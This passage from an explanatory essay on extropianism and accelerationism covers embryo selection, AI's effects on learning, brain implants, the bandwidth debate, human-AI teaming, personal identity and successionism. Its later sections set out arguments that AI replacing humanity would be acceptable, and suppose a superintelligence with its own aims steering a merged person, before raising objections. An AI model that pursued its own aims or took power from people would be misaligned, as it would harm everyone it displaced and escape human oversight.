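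Independent estimates are lower. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would gain about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo, using the genetic scores of the time. Scores have improved since, so the gain may now be larger, but it is still small compared with the usual differences between siblings. With a gain of 2.5 points, the chosen child would outscore a randomly picked sibling about 57 times in 100, rising to about 66 times with a gain of six points.

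Karavani's team checked the method on height, using 28 large families whose children had grown up. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of the families. Nobody can do the same check yet for children selected as embryos, because the first one publicly known was born in 2020, and her parents were selecting for a low risk of disease.

AI plays a smaller part in this than the companies' marketing might suggest. To build a genetic score, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results or years of schooling, estimate a tiny effect for each of many variants, and add up the effects an embryo carries. Because most of the effects simply add together, elaborate AI models have improved little on this sum. The scores are limited by the number of volunteers who have provided both their DNA and a good measure of their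 intelligence.

AI does have a direct role elsewhere in fertility clinics, where it uses images to judge which embryo is most likely to lead to a pregnancy. This treats infertility rather than enhancing anyone. In a trial of 1,066 patients that Peter Illingworth and colleagues published in 2024, 46.5% became pregnant when AI chose the embryo and 48.2% when specialists did. The trial could not show that AI was as good as the specialists, though AI was about ten times as fast.

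### Do people who use AI think better?

So many people use AI that even a small effect on their cognition would outweigh anything fertility clinics do. The best studies of this effect test people after they lose access to the AI.

| Study | Who took part | While using AI | Without it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, 2025 | Nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students practising mathematics | 48% better with an ordinary chatbot; 127% better with one that gave hints | 17% worse than students who never had it; no clear loss with hints |
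| Shen and Tamkin, 2026 | 52 programmers learning a new software library | Not significantly faster | 50% on a quiz, against 67% for those who worked unaided |
| Budzyń and colleagues, 2025 | Experienced doctors at four Polish centres looking for growths in the bowel | Not the subject of the study | Found growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI arrived |
| Kestin and colleagues, 2025 | 194 Harvard physics students | Studied with a specially designed AI tutor | Learned about twice as much as in a good class, in less time |

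The first two studies are randomised experiments, and both found that when an AI does the work, people finish the task but learn less. The study of doctors is worrying because they already had the skill, but it compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, such as how busy the clinics were. Kestin's study found a learning gain instead. His team's AI tutor gave one step at a time and made students think before it helped, much like the Turkish chatbot that gave hints. The students took their test straight afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long the gain lasted.

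Whether AI improves or weakens a mind therefore seems to depend on how people use it, and the easiest way to use it weakens the mind. This is a problem for accelerationists, because companies compete to make their products easy to use. It is less of a problem for More, whose principle of Self-Transformation always required effort as well as technology.

Professional Go players provide the clearest case of lasting gain. An AI beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and players everywhere began studying with such programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had barely changed for decades, and then rose after the AI appeared. Players also tried more new moves. They made those moves at the board without a machine, so the improvement was in the players. But they got it by studying, as they would from a superb teacher,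 and it is an improvement in one game. Nobody has shown that using AI raises a healthy adult's general intelligence or memory, and no AI-discovered drug has been shown to do so either. (Brain implants have helped paralysed people communicate, which is treatment.)

### Results that would show AI is speeding enhancement

Finding molecules faster is a real achievement, but both movements promise progress beyond that. The following results would support their claims, ordered from nearest to most distant.

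| Result | Where it stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI shortens the search for a candidate drug | Exists: about 13 months at Insilico, against two and a half to four years |
| AI-discovered drugs pass phase II clearly more often than others | No: about 40%, the usual rate, on few drugs |
| The whole path from idea to approval gets shorter | No example yet |
| People trained with AI keep a higher level of skill without it | Exists for Go; short-term in physics; the reverse in several other studies |
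| An AI-discovered drug slows ageing in healthy people | Untested; one signal in 42 lung patients |
| Children from selected embryos do better than their siblings, as predicted | Untested; the children are too young |
| Healthy people live longer because of something AI found | None |

Only the first and part of the fourth exist, and the first concerns treatment. The third could arrive within a few years if rentosertib succeeds, though the drug would be a treatment for IPF. The last will take longest, whatever AI can do. If Insilico gave rentosertib to healthy seventy-year-olds in 2027, in a trial as long as the one planned for metformin, results would come in 2033 at the earliest, within the window Amodei set for a century of progress.

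## Would people merge with AI or be replaced by it?

Go players have improved by studying with AI, but the best programs still beat all of them. If AI keeps improving faster than people do, a similar gap will open in most other skills. Supporters of merging with AI think people can close the gap by joining their minds to it.

### The case for joining

Ray Kurzweil gives the most optimistic account of merging with AI. In "The Singularity Is Nearer" (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect its outer layers to remote computers, and that this will multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He compares the change to the growth of our ancestors' brains. In his view, AI would become part of us, so it could not leave us behind.

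Sam Altman's reason for wanting a merger is closer to fear. In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merger is "probably our best-case scenario". Without one, he guessed that humanity would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 for a similar reason. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an AI policy commentator doubts that people can keep their grasp on the world without an "accelerated fusion of man and machine".

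Altman uses "merge" loosely. He thinks the merger has already begun, because phones tell us what to do, and that it might consist of people becoming close friends with a chatbot. But his argument about conflict requires a much closer union, since friends can still compete. Even a complete merger might not produce the "one team" he wants. Merged people could fight one another, as people do now, and there would still be some AIs that nobody had merged with.

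There are three main ways to merge:

- **Brain implants** connect a living brain to a computer and leave the brain as it is.
- **Gradual replacement** swaps parts of the brain for artificial ones, a few at a time, until little or none of the original is left.
- **Copying** means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer.

Of the proposed ways to merge people with machines, only implants exist, such as the cochlear implant, which does the work of damaged cells in the ear. In 2024 scientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is.

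### What brain implants can do

The best-documented user of a brain implant is a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In 2023, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, one AI model turns the signals into likely sounds and a language model turns those into words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute and kept a full-time job. He had managed six or seven words a minute with an interpreter or a head-controlled mouse.

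When he repeated sentences from a screen, the newest version of the system got 99.2% of the words right. Ordinary conversation was harder: the system got 53% of his sentences exactly right at the first attempt, he corrected another 13% himself, and he rated 26% mostly correct. The trial also involved only one man, with wires passing through his skull to a rack of computers that his carers took about 20 minutes to set up each day.

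Other groups have tried typing with brain-computer interfaces. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two paralysed people attempted the finger movements for an ordinary keyboard. The faster one reached a top speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. Neuralink had implanted its wireless device in 21 people by January 2026, and some typed at 40 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Neuralink hopes to reach 140 words a minute with a speech trial.

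The table adds two speech implants from 2023 and the speeds of healthy people, which come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a 2025 review.

| Method | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two speech implants, 2023 | 62 and 78 | About one word in four wrong |
| Attempted typing, 2026 | Up to 22 | 1.6% of words wrong |
| Neuralink typing, 2026 | Up to 40 | – |
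| Card and colleagues' speech implant, 2026 | 56 | 0.8% of words wrong on set sentences, more in conversation |
| Healthy person typing on a phone | 36 | – |
| Healthy person talking | 160 | – |

In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to start a pivotal trial for people with ALS, the kind of trial that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's trials by then and that the implant remains unapproved.

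No implant has been shown to make a healthy person more capable. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists trials for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or poor vision. In the company's most striking result, several participants could control a cursor faster than the 8 to 10 bits a second typical of able-bodied people using a mouse. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice. A healthy person would be risking brain surgery for slightly faster cursor control.

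*The Merge*, Vance's profile of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, describes AI as "fused right into his brain". But the implant reads the movements Arbaugh intends to make and doesn't help him choose them. A 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues came closer to enhancement. They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains, and stimulated each patient's memory centres with patterns based on that patient's own brain activity. Recall improved by about 35%, but the group was small, and many people with epilepsy already have poor memories.

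Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which wants to use ultrasound and specially designed proteins instead of putting electrodes in the brain. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts its first funding round at $252 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the startup's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, from the anonymous industry tracker BCI.INTEL, lists the device as not yet tested in people.

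### The bandwidth argument

Musk has said that communicating with a computer through your fingers is "just too slow", and that a faster link would let people live in symbiosis with AI. In 2024 he forecast link speeds of 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that the fingers are not what holds us back. A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five letters a word, that is ten letters a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces

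2 words × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

By the same formula, the man with ALS communicates at just under 5 bits a second, compared with about 13 in ordinary conversation. Musk's million bits would be 200,000 words, or roughly two novels, every second.

To check whether the hands were the bottleneck, Zheng and Meister looked at people who memorize a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder memorized the cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second, while barely using the fingers. Most other tasks they examined gave similar figures, even though the senses take in about a billion bits a second. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead of an implant. Paradromics, which makes brain implants, accepts that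 if people are this slow, a 1959 modem could transmit everything a person wanted to do.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the exact figure is disputed. Zheng and Meister's own table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising digits to 50 for recognising objects. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that 10 bits a second leaves out the brain's unconscious control of movement, such as keeping your balance as you walk. That is a good objection to treating 10 bits a second as the speed of the whole brain, but people who want to merge with AI mostly hope to share their thoughts.

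Some thought might also run faster than we can express it. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves this open because everyone measured so far was using an ordinary body. He expects better implants to bring real gains at first, by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors. After that, the limit would be how fast a person can form an intention and confirm that she means it. An implant could skip the confirmation, but it would then send words she had considered and decided not to say. Jiang also doubts that an implant could upload a skill, because a pianist's brain is adjusted to her own hands and the same pattern of activity would not suit somebody else's.

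The speed at which people take in information matters too. People read at roughly 28 to 45 bits a second, or about 340 to 540 words a minute. If an AI system produced a million words of work a day, a person would need 31 to 50 hours to read each day's output. If the limit is how fast people understand what they read, more electrodes will not help.

Even a slow link between a person and an AI is enough for giving orders. An owner can direct a large company with a few sentences a day, provided the staff understand what she wants and try to do it. So implants might help people stay in charge of AI without helping them keep pace with it.

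### Would the human part still contribute?

Supporters of merger also assume that a person and an AI together would do better than the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked alongside AI systems, mostly older kinds. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

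Generative AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, and the October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people working without it, enough to lift an average person above about 70% of those without AI. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the teams performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

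An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a person answers 70% of questions correctly and an AI answers 90%. She can't tell when the AI is wrong, but she uses her own answer instead of its answer a fifth of the time. Together they get 86% right (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70), which is 16 points better than she does alone and four points worse than the AI does alone. Something similar happened in a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 76%, those without it about 74%, and GPT-4 by itself about 90%.

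The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of a person and an AI beat both partners working alone when the person was the stronger one, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Teams did better where the partners divided the work, although the analysis couldn't establish whether the division was the cause. The experiments also varied enormously, and few could have used the newest models because peer review takes time. Newer models would probably make the human contribution smaller. In chess, a good player with a computer could once beat the computer alone, but today's best programs gain little or nothing from a human partner.

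A brain implant would speed up communication between a person and an AI, but the doctors in Goh's trial needed better judgment about when to trust the AI, not faster typing. Someone who always defers to the AI no longer contributes to the answer, though she may still choose the question.

### Merging with a toaster oven

In the online debate of January 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky dismissed the idea of merging with AI and compared it to trying to merge with your toaster oven. Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More replied that as AI becomes more capable, people will need to integrate with it more closely to cope.

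Their reply gives a reason to want a merger, but Yudkowsky was questioning whether the idea makes sense. A better answer is that brains adapt to machines surprisingly well. The man with ALS discovered on his own that he could use his implant nearly twice as fast by moving his face silently instead of trying to make sounds. People with cochlear implants learn to hear speech in signals that at first sound like noise.

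Unlike those devices, however, a superintelligence might have aims of its own. Connecting it to someone's brain would not make it share her aims, and would give it a new way to influence her. So she would first need an AI that reliably shared her aims. With such an AI, she would already be safe from the conflict Altman fears, even without the implant. Merger might still be worthwhile for the abilities it brought, but it would not remove the need to solve alignment.

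It could help if the machine parts were never a separate agent. Extra memory that works like a person's existing memory, for example, would be closer to gradual replacement.

### Would it still be you?

Max More wrote his doctoral dissertation, "The Diachronic Self" (1995), on what makes someone the same person over time. He built on the work of the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought psychological continuity is what matters in survival. On this view, you continue if your memories, intentions, beliefs and character carry on, with each stage causing the next. The material they run on does not matter in itself. More also gave weight to the direction of change, so that someone who deliberately becomes braver because she values courage keeps more of herself than someone whose character changes after a head injury.

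Gradual replacement fits this view well. Suppose surgeons swap each of a woman's neurons for an electronic part that responds to signals in exactly the same way. To finish in ten years, they would have to replace about 270 neurons a second. She goes on working, arguing and remembering her childhood, and she never seems to die.

Her experience might fade while her behaviour stays the same. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient in this situation going blind while hearing his own voice say that he could see perfectly. Another philosopher, David Chalmers, replied that this is very hard to believe, because the patient would be completely wrong about his own experience even though his brain was still working properly. His argument is persuasive but not decisive, because on integrated information theory, a well-known theory of consciousness, an ordinary digital computer would have almost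 no experience whatever program it ran. Asking the patient would not settle the question, since he would give the same answers either way.

To help anyone keep pace with AI, though, replacement parts have to work better than the originals. Suppose a woman adds AI modules that double her total thinking capacity every year. After twenty years she has a million times her original capacity, which is Kurzweil's figure, and her original brain supplies a millionth of the total. Max More could say that she is the same person if she chose every step for her own reasons. But after the first year the modules do half of her thinking, including her thinking about whether to add more. By the fifth year they do 97% of it. It becomes harder to tell whether she is still choosing, and the answer depends on whether the modules adopted her values or replaced them with their own.

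Copying raises a different problem, because the copy may not be the same person. If a clinic scans a dying man's brain without harming him and starts a copy on a computer, the copy remembers his wedding and believes it is him, but he still goes home and dies. If the scan destroys his brain instead, the copy is no different, and it is hard to see how killing the man could turn it into him. Parfit would say that we are asking the wrong question, because having a copy carry on is about as good as surviving, even if the copy isn't strictly you. People who agree can treat copying as a way to live longer, rather than just a way to leave behind a very good likeness.

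A mind copied onto a computer could run faster than a brain. But the economist Robin Hanson, a member of the old extropian mailing list, argued in "The Age of Em" (2016) that employers would make huge numbers of copies of perhaps fewer than a thousand very productive people. Wages would then fall to about the cost of running a copy, and these copies would still outcompete everyone else.

### The case for letting AI take over

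Some accelerationists do not mind if people can't keep up with AI by merging with it. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. The founders of e/acc profess no allegiance to biological bodies. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they distinguish themselves from transhumanists, and some, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. They call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat improving human beings as the only moral path.

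The founders' best argument is that most of the universe's energy is far from Earth and human bodies are poorly suited to space travel. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any spacecraft has gone, reaching the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than forty years. A machine could be switched off for the journey. So if minds do spread to the stars, most of them will probably be artificial. They add that if every species among our ancestors had feared new species branching off from it, we would never have existed.

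Richard Sutton, who shared computer science's Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, makes a more careful case. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession is inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No single body speaks for humanity or decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
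4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton thinks humanity's successors might be AIs or AI-enhanced people. He says we can choose to see them as strangers and be horrified, or as our offspring and be proud of them.

The comparison with children is the strongest part of the successionist case. Without a cure for ageing, everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years and other people will have replaced them. We don't usually call this a catastrophe, even though our descendants in ten thousand years may share few of our customs and none of our languages. A successionist can ask why it should matter so much that those descendants share our DNA. If a machine loved music, told jokes and cared about its friends, refusing to count it as an heir would look like prejudice. According to Musk, the Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist" for taking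 humanity's side.

### Objections to succession

The first problem with the comparison is that children don't usually kill their parents. People accept that the next generation will take over because they expect to live out their own lives and because their children will look after what they cared about. If AI takes over by force, eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, and no later civilisation can give those lives back. Successionists can reply that they aren't proposing this. The founders' notes don't call for killing anyone, and Sutton's successors could take over peacefully across several generations. But his fourth reason is only about who gains power, and doesn't show how they would treat those who lose it.

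Inevitability is a weak reason to welcome succession by AI. People once thought it inevitable that many children would die of smallpox, and they were right to grieve and to look for a vaccine. Extropians have particular reason to be suspicious of the argument, since they refuse to accept ageing merely because it is said to be inevitable. If some kind of succession is coming, that is a reason to take care over which kind.

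Another objection is that AI successors might not be conscious, since the founders of e/acc have no evidence that conscious minds would outcompete "zombies", which lack consciousness. Sutton's comparison of AI successors to offspring we can be proud of assumes that they would be conscious.

That objection ought to matter most to successionists, because it gives them a reason to wait. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AIs built today would be conscious, and a 0.1% chance each year that humanity destroys itself. Waiting ten years then carries about a 1% risk that humanity destroys itself before it builds any successors. The wait is worthwhile if research done in that time raises the chance of conscious successors from 50% to just over 50.5%. An accelerationist might answer that a society that waits will lose to one that doesn't, but she would then be arguing only that somebody will build the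 successors, not that they would be good.

Finally, nobody has asked the people who would be replaced. Successionists can reply that no generation asks its parents' permission to take over, and that no world body could consent for humanity, which is Sutton's first reason. But couples can have a child without their neighbours' agreement because the child will not take the neighbours' homes. The lack of anyone who can consent for humanity doesn't mean that a company may go ahead without consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient with no relatives to save her life, but he may not give her organs to someone he thinks would make better use of them.

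### Where the two movements part

Extropians and accelerationists want different outcomes. Max More wants people to become posthuman, so it matters to him that some people alive today survive the change. Verdon cares mainly that intelligence grows and spreads, and less about whether any of it used to be a person. There are exceptions on both sides, such as Moravec and Andreessen.

The difference matters in practice when AI advances faster than the technology for merging with it. By December 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while brain implants had helped a few dozen paralysed people use a computer. If that gap widens, an accelerationist like Verdon does not lose what he values most, but an extropian may lose the chance to become posthuman. She therefore has a reason to want AI to slow down until the technology for merging catches up.
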